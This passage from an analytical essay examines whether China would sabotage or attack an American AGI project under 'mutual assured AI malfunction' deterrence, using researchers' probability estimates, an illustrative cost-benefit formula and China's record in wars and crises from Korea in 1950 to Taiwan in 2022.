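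Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), treats the analogy with MAD as the strategy's most notable proposal. The analogy has a weakness, because MAD only requires a government to threaten a response to a nuclear attack, which it can recognise when it happens, while MAIM requires it to recognise a bid for dominance and act before the bid succeeds. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. If Beijing misread the signs, it could sabotage a harmless product or miss a dangerous one.

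### Three claims

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, divides the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything comparable (about 70 percent).
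- A China that expects this will act against American AI (about 60 percent).
- Washington will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Disempowerment here means the Party loses power altogether or China stops being a great power. Chinese action counts only if it delays American AI by at least six months.

Delaney's case for why China might fear disempowerment starts with recursive self-improvement, which could make a small lead decisive and let the leader design wonder weapons and interfere with everyone else's AI. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination first among MAIM's key points. An American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China. But Delaney thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise China's nuclear weapons, because their command systems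 can stay off any network and an attempt to disable every missile might leave China with dozens of warheads to retaliate with.

Delaney's 70 percent is mostly a forecast. He expects China to become much more aware of AI's importance in the coming years, but notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. He argues that China's spies are good enough to keep its beliefs fairly close to the truth. Sherman Kent's board reasoned similarly in 1962, when it assumed that Moscow must know how angry Americans were about Cuba. But while spies can report what an American lab has built, they can't report how that will affect the balance of power, which informed Americans also disagree about. Delaney concedes that this is much harder to predict.

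Whether China would act also depends on how fast American AI improves. Beijing might not notice a very sudden improvement in time, while a slow one might never give the Americans a decisive lead. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to react if the transition took months or years.

Beijing might fear an American lead and still decide against sabotage. Delaney's best argument that it would act is that no American promise could fully reassure it. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change, and once it had a decisive advantage, it would face few consequences for breaking its word. But Beijing would also have good reasons to hold back. It would fear retaliation, especially for an attack on American soil, and it might expect to stay close enough behind the Americans that they never gained a decisive lead.

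Beijing might also never find the right moment to act, because Washington could expand its computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. This is a fair point about deterring Washington, but it is less useful for predicting what Beijing would do, because a leadership without a clear red line of its own can keep putting off the decision.

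Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. So a government's hostility to the United States is a poor predictor of sabotage unless we also know what else it could do about the American lead.

*Backing down.* Delaney thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and that a China worried enough to use sabotage would probably also agree to limit its own AI. But hawks in Washington could treat any concession as weakness, or the United States could continue developing AI in underground data centres. The United States might also think Beijing was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

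Multiplying the three probabilities gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China acts effectively, and about a 17 percent chance that it does so and Washington refuses to back down. That last outcome, which MAIM's supporters should fear most, is about two-thirds as likely as the slowdown they hope for. This is rough arithmetic on one researcher's judgments, and the claims are not fully independent because, as Delaney points out, Beijing is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. A scenario writer therefore has to decide what Beijing believes about Washington as well as about AI.

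### When would an attack pay?

An attack on American AI pays for Beijing if:

b × s × D > C

Here b is the probability Beijing assigns to being disempowered if it does nothing, and s is the chance the attack would prevent that. D is the harm disempowerment would do, and C is the expected harm to China from attacking, including from retaliation. The numbers that follow are invented.

Let D be 100, and suppose an open attack has a 60 percent chance of working and would bring China expected losses of 40. If b is 0.8, the attack's expected benefit is 48, which exceeds those losses, but if b is 0.3, the benefit is only 18. Covert action might work only one time in five but bring expected losses of just 5. It would then be worthwhile even at b = 0.3, where its expected benefit is 6. So Beijing could rationally try covert sabotage without being at all sure that American AI threatened its survival.

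A worthwhile option isn't necessarily the best one, however. The table adds an effort to catch up, which costs 10 and has a 50% chance of preventing disempowerment.

| Option | s | C | Pays if b is above | Net value at b = 0.3 | Net value at b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 0.6 | 40 | 0.67 | −22 | 8 |
| Covert action | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 11 |
| Catching up | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | 5 | 30 |

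Even at b = 0.8, when an open attack is worthwhile, Beijing would do better with covert action, and better still by trying to catch up. An open attack beats covert action only if b is above 0.875. With these numbers, it never beats trying to catch up, even if Beijing is certain that it will otherwise lose everything. But at b = 0.9, Beijing would prefer an open attack if trying to catch up had less than about a 27 percent chance of working.

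So even if Beijing is convinced that AGI is decisive, it may not attack while it thinks China can catch up, which Chinese technologists tend to believe. Beijing could also combine these options, for example by spending more on chips while its hackers try to slow the Americans down.

The formula treats a 40 percent chance of a disastrous war like any other potential loss, but real leaders may refuse to take such a risk, or may take it in anger. The formula also requires Beijing's own numbers rather than an American's guess at them.

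Beijing would probably be very unsure of b, and the effect of that uncertainty is hard to predict. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an Argentine university's repost of the abstract of a RAND paper on preventive action, finds that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong. Uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume Perry World House produced with RAND, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. It also considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power within reach of many more people. If AGI mainly spread destructive power, an American lead would be much less of a threat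 to Beijing, and both governments would have the same new problem.

### The state in the lead may be likelier to attack

The most detailed study of the question, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), concludes that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. It develops a framework of variables that affect the risk and applies it to three scenarios for how such a war could start. It also concludes that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

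*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, lists the four variables in the later version of the study.

- *The expected shift in power.* The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.
- *How well preventive action would work.* Leaders have less reason to attack if the other side could soon rebuild.
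- *What it would cost.* The greatest cost would be escalation to a general war.
- *Whether conflict seems inevitable anyway.* This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands without fighting.

In the invented formula, the expected shift and the fear of later demands are in b and D, while effectiveness is s and cost is C. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might risk war if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and if they also thought they could use force without starting a general war. Both conditions have to hold, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the first condition fails because the country behind still has time to adapt.

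The two versions of the study reach the same conclusion but word it differently. The working paper compares the chances of "preventive war" in the two cases. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls the probability of war low but compares the chances of "preventive attacks". The change matters for scenario writers because a limited attack need not lead to war. Even if war is unlikely, a government might order a cyberattack on a data centre because it expects no war to follow.

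Most American scenarios assume that the United States reaches AGI first. In that case it would hold the monopoly, and any attack to preserve it would be an American attack on China. American planners who study only whether China would attack the United States may be studying the less likely case. CNAS at least considers the reverse when it proposes an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI.

The formula suggests why the leader might be more willing to attack, though Burdette and Demelash don't make this argument. A country that already has AGI knows that AGI is possible and knows much more about what a rival's AGI would do. It might also be able to use AGI to make an attack more effective and to protect itself from retaliation. The country behind has to guess at all of this. China would have the same temptation to attack if it reached AGI first.

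Beijing might also expect an American attack. If Chinese leaders believed the United States would stop China from ever building its own AGI, they would have another reason to fear an American lead, even if they thought they could eventually catch up.

Clark concludes from the study that leaders who are convinced of how powerful AI may become are more likely to attack, which is uncomfortable because telling governments about that power seems obviously right. Delaney even includes raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM. Americans could thus help create the belief that their scenarios already assume Beijing holds.

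### What else could Beijing do?

Sabotage and attack are only part of Beijing's range of responses, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the milder ones.

| Response | What Beijing would have to believe | Evidence from China |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | The lead matters, and China can close it | Strong: official plans, company spending and the record of Chinese models |
| Espionage and copying | Knowing the American method would save time | Fairly strong for copying model outputs; weaker for stealing models |
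| Economic pressure | Washington would give something up to end it | Moderate, but from disputes over trade and chips |
| Covert sabotage | Delay is worth having, and retaliation is avoidable | Many documented cyber operations, but no public evidence of a plan against AI projects |
| Coercion over Taiwan | A crisis there would help more than it hurt | Strong that Beijing wants Taiwan; weak that AGI would decide when it acts |
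| Open attack | Disempowerment is close and nothing else will stop it | None in public |

Espionage is a partial substitute for sabotage. Delaney notes that if China could keep stealing American models late into a period of rapid progress, the Americans might never get a large lead, and Beijing would have no need to attack. This complicates the usual American advice to improve security at the labs. Better security would make cyberattacks harder, but it would also deprive Beijing of its safest way to keep up and hide how far ahead the Americans were. Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as an option for those who favour MAIM. Few American officials would want to defend that in public, and it would leave the models open to theft by criminals.

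Economic pressure gets little attention in this debate, although Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, during its 2025 trade dispute with Washington. Such restrictions are reversible and leave room for a bargain. They would also hurt American chip supplies without Beijing having to identify which company was closest to AGI.

Covert sabotage is the most plausible of the hostile responses, because it takes few resources and states already carry out cyberattacks on one another. But evidence that China can carry out sabotage doesn't show that it would do so over AGI. For its Red Kraken exercise, CSIS also trained the AI agent that played Beijing on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with the Chinese military effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on American transport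 networks. Beijing aimed to delay American forces and create political trouble for the president. The designers were using the record of Chinese cyber operations to imagine a war over Taiwan, not one started by an American lead in AI.

A crisis over Taiwan could still make attacks on AI more likely. Delaney thinks sabotage on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. AI would then be one target in a war with another cause. A Chinese blockade would also be hard for Washington to interpret during an AGI race. Beijing has wanted Taiwan since long before the race began, but American officials could easily mistake that old ambition for a response to AGI because of the island's chip industry. Any damage to that industry would also hurt China.

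An open attack on American data centres would be a far greater step than sabotage. Delaney says strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, though he adds that strategic ideas can change quickly and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Data centres have since been attacked in at least one conflict, when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States and struck buildings in the Gulf, whereas China would be starting a conflict by bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

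The best Chinese evidence that Beijing might take AGI seriously enough to sabotage or attack concerns nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, report that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. An American AI that threatened China's ability to retaliate would directly undermine that stability. Beijing might reasonably fear such a system more than one that could replace a million programmers, even if the latter did more for American growth. But this evidence doesn't show that Chinese strategists expect AGI to threaten that stability.

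### Making an attack less attractive

Katzke and Futerman don't try to show that superintelligence would be decisive. They take the assumptions of Americans who want to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want to survive, and follow them through. If both are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited war to stop it. They find three ways a country could race without a serious danger of war:

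- Its rivals don't understand what is at stake.
- It can keep the project secret.
- Its rivals think they can win.

They consider secrecy unlikely for a project of that size. But the other two roughly fit Beijing in 2026, since its leaders show little sign of thinking AGI is decisive and its technologists expect to catch up. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now. It also weakens the American case for racing, because a China that doesn't think AGI is decisive has little reason to rush to build it first. It is inconsistent to argue both that America must race because China is determined to win and that the race is safe because Beijing is indifferent.

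Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which works like the coordination game in Abraham and colleagues' model, and want an agreement that both sides can verify.

Others propose steps Washington could take alone. Frelinger and Mueller suggest making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's military AI. Their strategy tries neither to win the race nor to slow it. Burdette and Demelash similarly suggest spreading computing across hardened sites with spare capacity, so that an attack on a few of them could not stop development. In the invented example, cutting an open attack's chance of success from 60 to 40 percent would deter a Beijing with b at 0.8, because the attack would be worth only 32 and Beijing would still lose 40 by launching it.

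But the hardened sites that protect against an attack would also let Washington keep racing toward AGI during one. If Beijing was already frightened and saw them being built, it might act before they were ready. A threat of severe retaliation, which Delaney lists as another option, would give Beijing more to lose by attacking but would not make it less afraid of an American AGI.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. He would rather reduce the fear behind such threats through mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) work out in more detail how the United States could promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning not to use AI to threaten their survival.

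Their most useful observation is that Beijing is unlikely to be certain that an American AGI would end China's independence. For that to happen, a decisive advantage has to be possible, the United States has to be on track to get it, and Washington has to want to use it that way. Suppose Beijing gives each condition a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. Then b, the chance that all three hold, is about 0.73, and under the earlier assumptions an open attack is worth about 44, just enough to be worthwhile. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, from 90 to 80 percent, the attack would be worth about 39 and no longer be worthwhile. Washington therefore wouldn't need Beijing's complete trust. The reassurance might not need to last forever either, if Beijing expected to catch up eventually.

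Making even a modest promise believable is difficult. Patell and Guest describe two problems:

- *The power shift.* A United States that meant to trample China could behave well until it had a decisive advantage and then stop. To be convincing, a promise has to carry a penalty larger than anything an aggressive government could gain by breaking it. Ordinary embarrassment wouldn't be enough, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China that had turned out to be inconvenient.
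- *The type shift.* The people in charge change, and so do their aims. Beijing could believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what such power would do to anybody who held it.

They therefore also look for ways to make trampling difficult or impossible, whatever a later president wanted. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how their models behave. In Delaney's stricter version, the AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also need a way to check that the model really had the rule and that the US military had no other model without it.

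Patell and Guest argue that such restraint would benefit the United States by avoiding a terrible war, though some Americans would call it a concession to China. They add that at points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. They don't claim that restraint is the best policy, and they accept that it would probably fail if Beijing were sure that the United States would gain an advantage and had hostile intentions.

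Washington would also have to reassure Beijing about American companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Those military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. Since then, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received Pentagon awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who saw Anthropic as part of the American state would weigh that remark against a president's promises.

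## What does China's record in wars and crises show?

China has gone to war against stronger countries, but it is not known to have used force to stop one of them from developing a technology. Its leaders have mostly fought over land, neighbouring allies and the status of Taiwan. A scenario writer who has Beijing bomb a data centre therefore needs to explain why AGI would be different. Scenarios in which Beijing quietly accepts any American lead also need explaining, because China fought the United States in Korea.

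### What scholars expect

Strategic culture means the lasting beliefs of a state's elite about when and how force works. Chinese officials describe theirs as uniquely peaceful. Alastair Iain Johnston challenged this in *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of China's classic military texts and the Ming dynasty's policy towards the Mongols. He found one set of ideas, associated with Confucius and Mencius, that favours diplomacy and good example, and another that treats conflict as normal and force as effective. He concluded that only the second guided what rulers did. If Johnston is right, we would expect China to attack when it is strong enough to win and wait when it is weak.

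Scobell (2002), in *China and Strategic Culture*, argues that both sets of ideas matter. Chinese leaders sincerely believe that their country is peaceful, but they also believe that any war it fights is just, and they see threats everywhere, at home as well as abroad. They define defence so broadly that it can include striking first. Scobell calls the result a "cult of defense". Leaders who think this way would turn to force fairly readily and regard it as self-defence, so Beijing's claim to have a purely defensive policy is weak evidence of whether it would sabotage an American AGI project.

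The theory is better at predicting how Beijing would justify force than when it would use it. Scobell thinks this culture has been constant, and a constant can't explain why China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958 but mostly left them alone in between.

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel, 2007) tries to explain when China uses force in territorial disputes. Fravel counts 23 such disputes since 1949, and finds that China used force in six and offered concessions in 17. He defines a state's bargaining power in a dispute by how much of the land it holds and how well it can project military power over the rest. China usually fought when an adversary was improving its position on either measure. It used force against strong neighbours such as India and the Soviet Union but not against weak ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it attacks whenever it can win easily.

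In *Windows and War*, Christensen applies similar reasoning to China's overall security instead of single disputes. According to *What Will Drive China to War?*, he thinks the Party fights when it sees a window of vulnerability opening near its borders or a window of opportunity closing. Beijing could see an approaching American AGI as either. In Fravel's narrower theory, AGI would have to change the balance over a particular place, most likely Taiwan, to prompt an attack. Beijing would probably respond there, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect an attack on a data centre in Virginia.

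Whiting's *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan* (2001) examines how China used force in eight cases and finds that it balanced taking risks with managing them. According to *China's Rap Sheet*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, China's leaders tended to exaggerate threats, take on superior enemies, give warnings and try to seize the initiative. They often underestimated their opponents' response.

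### Seven crises

| Crisis | Trigger | Risk China ran | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | American-led forces entered North Korea | War with a nuclear-armed United States | Armistice in 1953, near the original dividing line |
| India, 1962 | India set up posts on disputed land, and Beijing feared for its control of Tibet | A longer war while other threats were growing | China declared a ceasefire after a month and pulled back |
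| Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet troops built up and patrolled aggressively | War with a nuclear superpower | Months of Soviet pressure, then talks |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Vietnam allied with Moscow and invaded Cambodia | A Soviet attack from the north | China withdrew within weeks; Vietnam stayed in Cambodia |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | The United States gave Taiwan's president a visa | A clash with the US Navy | Washington sent two carrier groups; the exercises ended |
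| Aircraft collision, 2001 | A Chinese fighter hit an American reconnaissance plane | A crisis nobody had planned | China freed the crew after an American letter of regret |
| Taiwan, 2022 | The Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan | An accident or clash during live firing | The exercises ended after about a week |

In the early hours of 3 October 1950, Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. The warning reached Washington, but American officials thought the ambassador was too friendly to Beijing and suspected a bluff. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had already said on television that intervention would be madness. On 12 October the CIA judged that China probably wouldn't intervene on a large scale that year, partly because it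 believed China's leaders feared war with the United States and had missed the best time militarily to step in. Chinese troops began crossing into Korea a week later.

The CIA was right that entering the Korean War would be dangerous for China, but it gave too little weight to what Beijing thought it would lose by staying out. Godwin and Miller (2013) write in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, that China wanted to preserve a communist ally and keep American forces off its border. By China's own count, more than 180,000 of its soldiers died. China's intervention is the best evidence that Beijing would accept grave risks against a technologically superior United States. But China was responding to an army advancing towards it, which is much easier to recognise than a laboratory approaching AGI.

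*India.* In 1962, China faced threats from both India and Taiwan but went to war only with India. That spring and summer, India occupied about 3,000 square kilometres of disputed land by setting up 36 new posts, some behind Chinese positions. India was itself responding to earlier Chinese advances, so both governments could believe they were defending their own territory. Meanwhile, Taiwan was mobilising to attack the mainland, and Beijing sent five divisions to the coast. On 23 June, an American ambassador assured his Chinese counterpart that Washington had no intention of supporting an attack. According to Fravel, the Americans also dissuaded Taiwan from launching one, and China did not use force there.

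Beijing got no such relief from India and attacked it in October 1962. This comparison gives some support to Americans who hope to reassure Beijing about AI, but a promise not to misuse AGI would be harder to check than whether Taiwan had invaded, which China could see for itself.

*The Soviet border.* In March 1969, some 300 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. Godwin and Miller are unsure why. Mao may have wanted to show that the Soviet build-up didn't intimidate him, or to prepare for better relations with the United States. If the ambush was meant to deter the stronger Soviet Union, it failed. Moscow responded by keeping up the clashes for months, which Godwin and Miller think Beijing could not have anticipated.

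China's 1979 war with Vietnam went badly for China. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, cites an estimate of 20,000 Chinese soldiers killed, but credits China with showing that Moscow would not, or could not in time, fight for its new ally. Fravel leaves this war out of his count because territory was not the main motive, but it fits Christensen's broader argument because Beijing feared Soviet encirclement.

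Stevens sees a shared pattern in the wars of 1962, 1969 and 1979, which he calls "war by punishment". China strikes a sudden, painful blow and withdraws before the enemy can organise a response. An AI programme would be a poor target for this kind of war. A single blow might persuade a government to abandon a border post, but Washington would probably respond by protecting its data centres and spending more on them.

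Recent crises have been much less violent. In March 1996, before Taiwan's presidential election, China fired missiles into the sea near the island's main ports, but it announced the impact areas beforehand so that nobody would mistake the exercises for an invasion. Ross, in *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, treats the American visa issued to Taiwan's president in 1995 as the latest of several steps that seemed to signal a change in US policy on Taiwan. Beijing expected the United States to send one carrier group in response to the missiles, but it sent two.

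The collision in April 2001 killed the Chinese pilot, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Beijing did not choose this crisis, so the episode shows more about how China ends confrontations than about why it starts them. In later years, China mostly used civilian vessels to harass American surveillance ships, which Godwin and Miller interpret as an attempt to limit escalation.

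When Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in August 2022, China fired ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan, some of them over the island, and broke off several military talks with the United States. But it began the main exercises only after she had left. Chinese forces kept operating closer to Taiwan afterwards, a gain Beijing made without a battle.

### Would there be a warning?

Godwin and Miller find that China has usually warned an adversary before risking a major war. Official protests come first, then commentary in authoritative newspapers and statements by leaders, which hint at force and eventually threaten it openly. Beijing explains why using force would be justified and warns others not to mistake its restraint for weakness. It usually moves troops where the adversary can see them. Godwin and Miller consider 1969 the one possible exception.

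Stevens, by contrast, thinks China prefers to strike first and by surprise, and that the diplomacy and visible build-up that usually precede a Western war could be missing. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a government can threaten war for months and still surprise its enemy with the time and place of the attack. India had plenty of warning in 1962, but the scale of China's offensive still shocked it.

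But the two accounts would lead an American official to interpret Chinese silence differently. If Godwin and Miller are right, an absence of threats over American AI is reassuring, at least about open force. Whiting was less confident that the old pattern would continue. He pointed out that China used to need time to gather its forces, so it lost little by giving a warning, whereas missiles are more effective in a sudden strike. Cyberattacks also benefit from surprise, and would fail more easily if Beijing announced them. Godwin and Miller's evidence therefore gives reasonable grounds to doubt a scenario in which China bombs a data centre without warning, but it helps little in judging the chance of covert sabotage.

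### When the other side had better weapons

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly when it tested a bomb in August 1949, a few weeks before the Communists founded the People's Republic. China had no bomb until 1964. Before then, it fought the United States in Korea, and in 1955 Washington threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. Mao publicly dismissed the bomb as a paper tiger, but in January 1955 his government decided to build one.

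China came closest to using force over an American weapon in 1958. The year before, Beijing had learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-armed Matador missiles on Taiwan. Fravel includes the missiles among the developments that convinced Chinese leaders they were losing ground. In August 1958, China began shelling Jinmen, a small Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast. Mao said the main purpose was to test American resolve, and he also wanted a crisis to rally the public behind the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform the economy.

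China's gunners fired on Taiwanese supply ships rather than the missiles, and they avoided the American vessels escorting those ships. So a new American weapon can help push Beijing into a crisis, but in this case it was one of several grievances in a fight over territory. China also chose a target that was unlikely to start a war with the United States.

The Strategic Defense Initiative is a better comparison with AGI, because it sought a technology that the United States did not yet have and might never get. President Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would try to build a shield against nuclear missiles. A working shield could have made China's small arsenal useless. In March 1986, four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, urging him not to let the country fall behind in advanced technology. Deng approved the idea within days. The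 resulting 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter, paid for research in fields including lasers, space, computing, automation and biotechnology.

The programme shows that alarm at an American project can quickly reach China's top leaders and lead to a large national effort. It was a broad investment in science, much of it with civilian uses, rather than a crash programme to build one weapon. An AGI scenario in which Beijing responds to an American breakthrough by funding robotics, chips and a dozen other fields would fit this precedent better than one in which it stakes everything on a single model.

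Some Chinese strategists later concluded that the American shield had been a trick. Scobell reports that Li Jijun, an influential general, thought Washington never intended to build it and wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. An official who remembered the episode this way could suspect that an American AGI announcement was also meant to scare a rival into overspending. He would have little reason to risk war over a system he thought was a bluff, but he might also be slow to act if it was real.

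China has usually responded to a demonstrated American or Soviet advantage by changing its own forces. Stevens writes that the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 showed how badly Mao's lightly armed infantry would fare against Soviet tanks and aircraft, and the Gulf War of 1991 showed what American precision weapons could do. China adopted new military guidelines after each war, in 1980 and 1993. After the Gulf War, it also looked for "trump card" weapons, such as mines, that could offset American strengths without matching them. Chinese analysts cited by Scobell thought advanced American systems were hard to operate, vulnerable and likely to spread to other countries fairly soon. If their successors think the same about AI, China may put more effort into disrupting an American military AI in wartime than into stopping the United States from developing it.

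Missile defence became a problem for China again in 2002, when the United States left the treaty that had limited it. China built more mobile missiles, put several warheads on some of them and developed gliding weapons that are harder to intercept. In 2007, it destroyed one of its own satellites in a test that also demonstrated a way to attack the sensors that missile defence depends on.

Beijing did try to stop one deployment. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system, and Beijing complained that its radar could see into China. China cut tourism to South Korea and closed many shops belonging to Lotte, which had supplied the land, but the system stayed in place. This was coercion over a military technology, but it was economic and aimed at an American ally rather than the United States.

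China has also expanded its nuclear arsenal quickly. The Pentagon estimated that it had warheads numbering in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and satellite images revealed hundreds of new missile silos. Outsiders disagree about whether Beijing fears that American missile defences and precision weapons could prevent it from retaliating, or wants more freedom to threaten force over Taiwan. If the main motive is fear, China has responded by building more missiles, and it could do so again if AI further threatened its ability to retaliate. But this would take years, and it would help only if AI threatened the missiles themselves rather than the command systems behind them.

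For most of this period, China had no realistic way to attack American laboratories or arsenals without risking its own destruction, so its behavior could reflect weakness more than restraint. India provides a limited test of this explanation, because China didn't attack India's nuclear program after its first test in 1974, even though China had had the bomb for a decade. But India was behind China, so we can infer little from this case about how Beijing would treat a rival that was pulling ahead.

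Cyberattacks now let Beijing reach American companies at much lower risk. Covert sabotage also might not appear in the public record, since a historian could much more easily miss a failed Chinese attempt to corrupt an American weapons project than an air raid on one. The record is therefore considerably stronger evidence against an open attack than against a secret one.

### China as the target

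China's leaders have themselves twice faced a possible preventive attack on their nuclear program. In 1963, President Kennedy's officials were alarmed that China would soon have a nuclear bomb. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, tried to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would consider joint action to prevent it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China's leaders knew an attack was possible and considered delaying their first test until they had built safer sites inland, but Mao chose to go ahead, and China tested its bomb in October.

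The Soviet threat in 1969 was more immediate. According to Godwin and Miller, Moscow moved a bomber squadron from Eastern Europe to Central Asia, where it seemed to practise for an attack on a Chinese nuclear facility at Lanzhou. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier at Beijing's airport in September, and the two agreed to reopen border talks. Chinese leaders were still frightened enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, but they did not strike first.

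In both cases, a country that was ahead considered attacking one that was catching up. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the state in the lead is more likely to attack. They also judge that the danger is low, which fits with both governments holding back.

These episodes give Beijing reason to take seriously American talk of stopping a Chinese AGI. They also suggest how it might protect such a programme. In the 1960s, China dispersed its industry inland, pressed on with its bomb and negotiated when the threat became acute. A Chinese leader who followed that example would spread data centres across remote provinces and try to finish the AGI before anyone could stop him. American intelligence could easily mistake this for a secret bid for dominance.

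### How far the record applies to Xi

Mao or Deng made the decisions in every case up to 1979. Both had commanded armies in a civil war, and Whiting worried that their successors had no military experience. China has had 23 territorial disputes but has fought only a few wars, most of them more than 40 years ago. Scholars also disagree about individual cases. Fravel thinks China seized islands from South Vietnam in 1974 to halt a decline in its position, while Stevens emphasises that South Vietnam was collapsing and had lost American military support. If Stevens is right, Beijing might be more likely to use force in response to a moment of American weakness than to an American lead.

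China has become far more powerful, but this has not led it to use more force. Zhang (2019) finds that China has relied largely on non-military coercion in the South China Sea since 2007, despite great improvements in its armed forces. It became more assertive near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat in 2010 and bought three of the islands in 2012. *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (Fravel, 2016) argues that Japan's actions challenged a weak Chinese position, much as in Fravel's earlier cases.

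Xi's tolerance for risk seems to have varied. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes a bold first term, then a more hesitant policy after the trade war of 2018 caught him unprepared. He became more willing to retaliate in the last months of the Biden administration, when China began to respond faster and more forcefully to American export controls, but by economic means. This is probably the most relevant recent evidence, because it concerns technology and an American attempt to stay ahead.

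FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) warns that Xi Jinping could become reckless if China's problems left him with fewer options and less time, because a crisis might seem the best way to preserve the regime's legitimacy. It adds that deterrence and ways to back down could prevent this. Past behavior gives the warning limited support. Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* found that Chinese leaders compromised over territory when they faced threats at home, including after the revolt in Tibet and the Tiananmen protests. Fravel's *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023) argues that unrest at home would not lead China's leaders to start a fight, but would make them readier to respond when they feel threatened from abroad. The timing of an American AGI could therefore matter, because a leadership already dealing with unemployment or unrest might find it more threatening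 than a confident one would.

Xi's purges of the military command make the record even harder to apply. Re: Russia's *Trump's Window* (2026) reports that some analysts think the purges have strengthened his control and raised the risk of escalation over Taiwan. But the purges also removed General Zhang Youxia, one of the few senior officers with combat experience, which he gained fighting Vietnam. Inexperienced commanders might make a complicated operation more likely to fail. Xi could be more cautious if he distrusts his army, or less cautious if his commanders are too frightened to tell him about its weaknesses. A cyberattack on an American laboratory would depend much less on those commanders, since the Ministry of State Security could carry it out.

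## How do Chinese analysts read American talk of a race?

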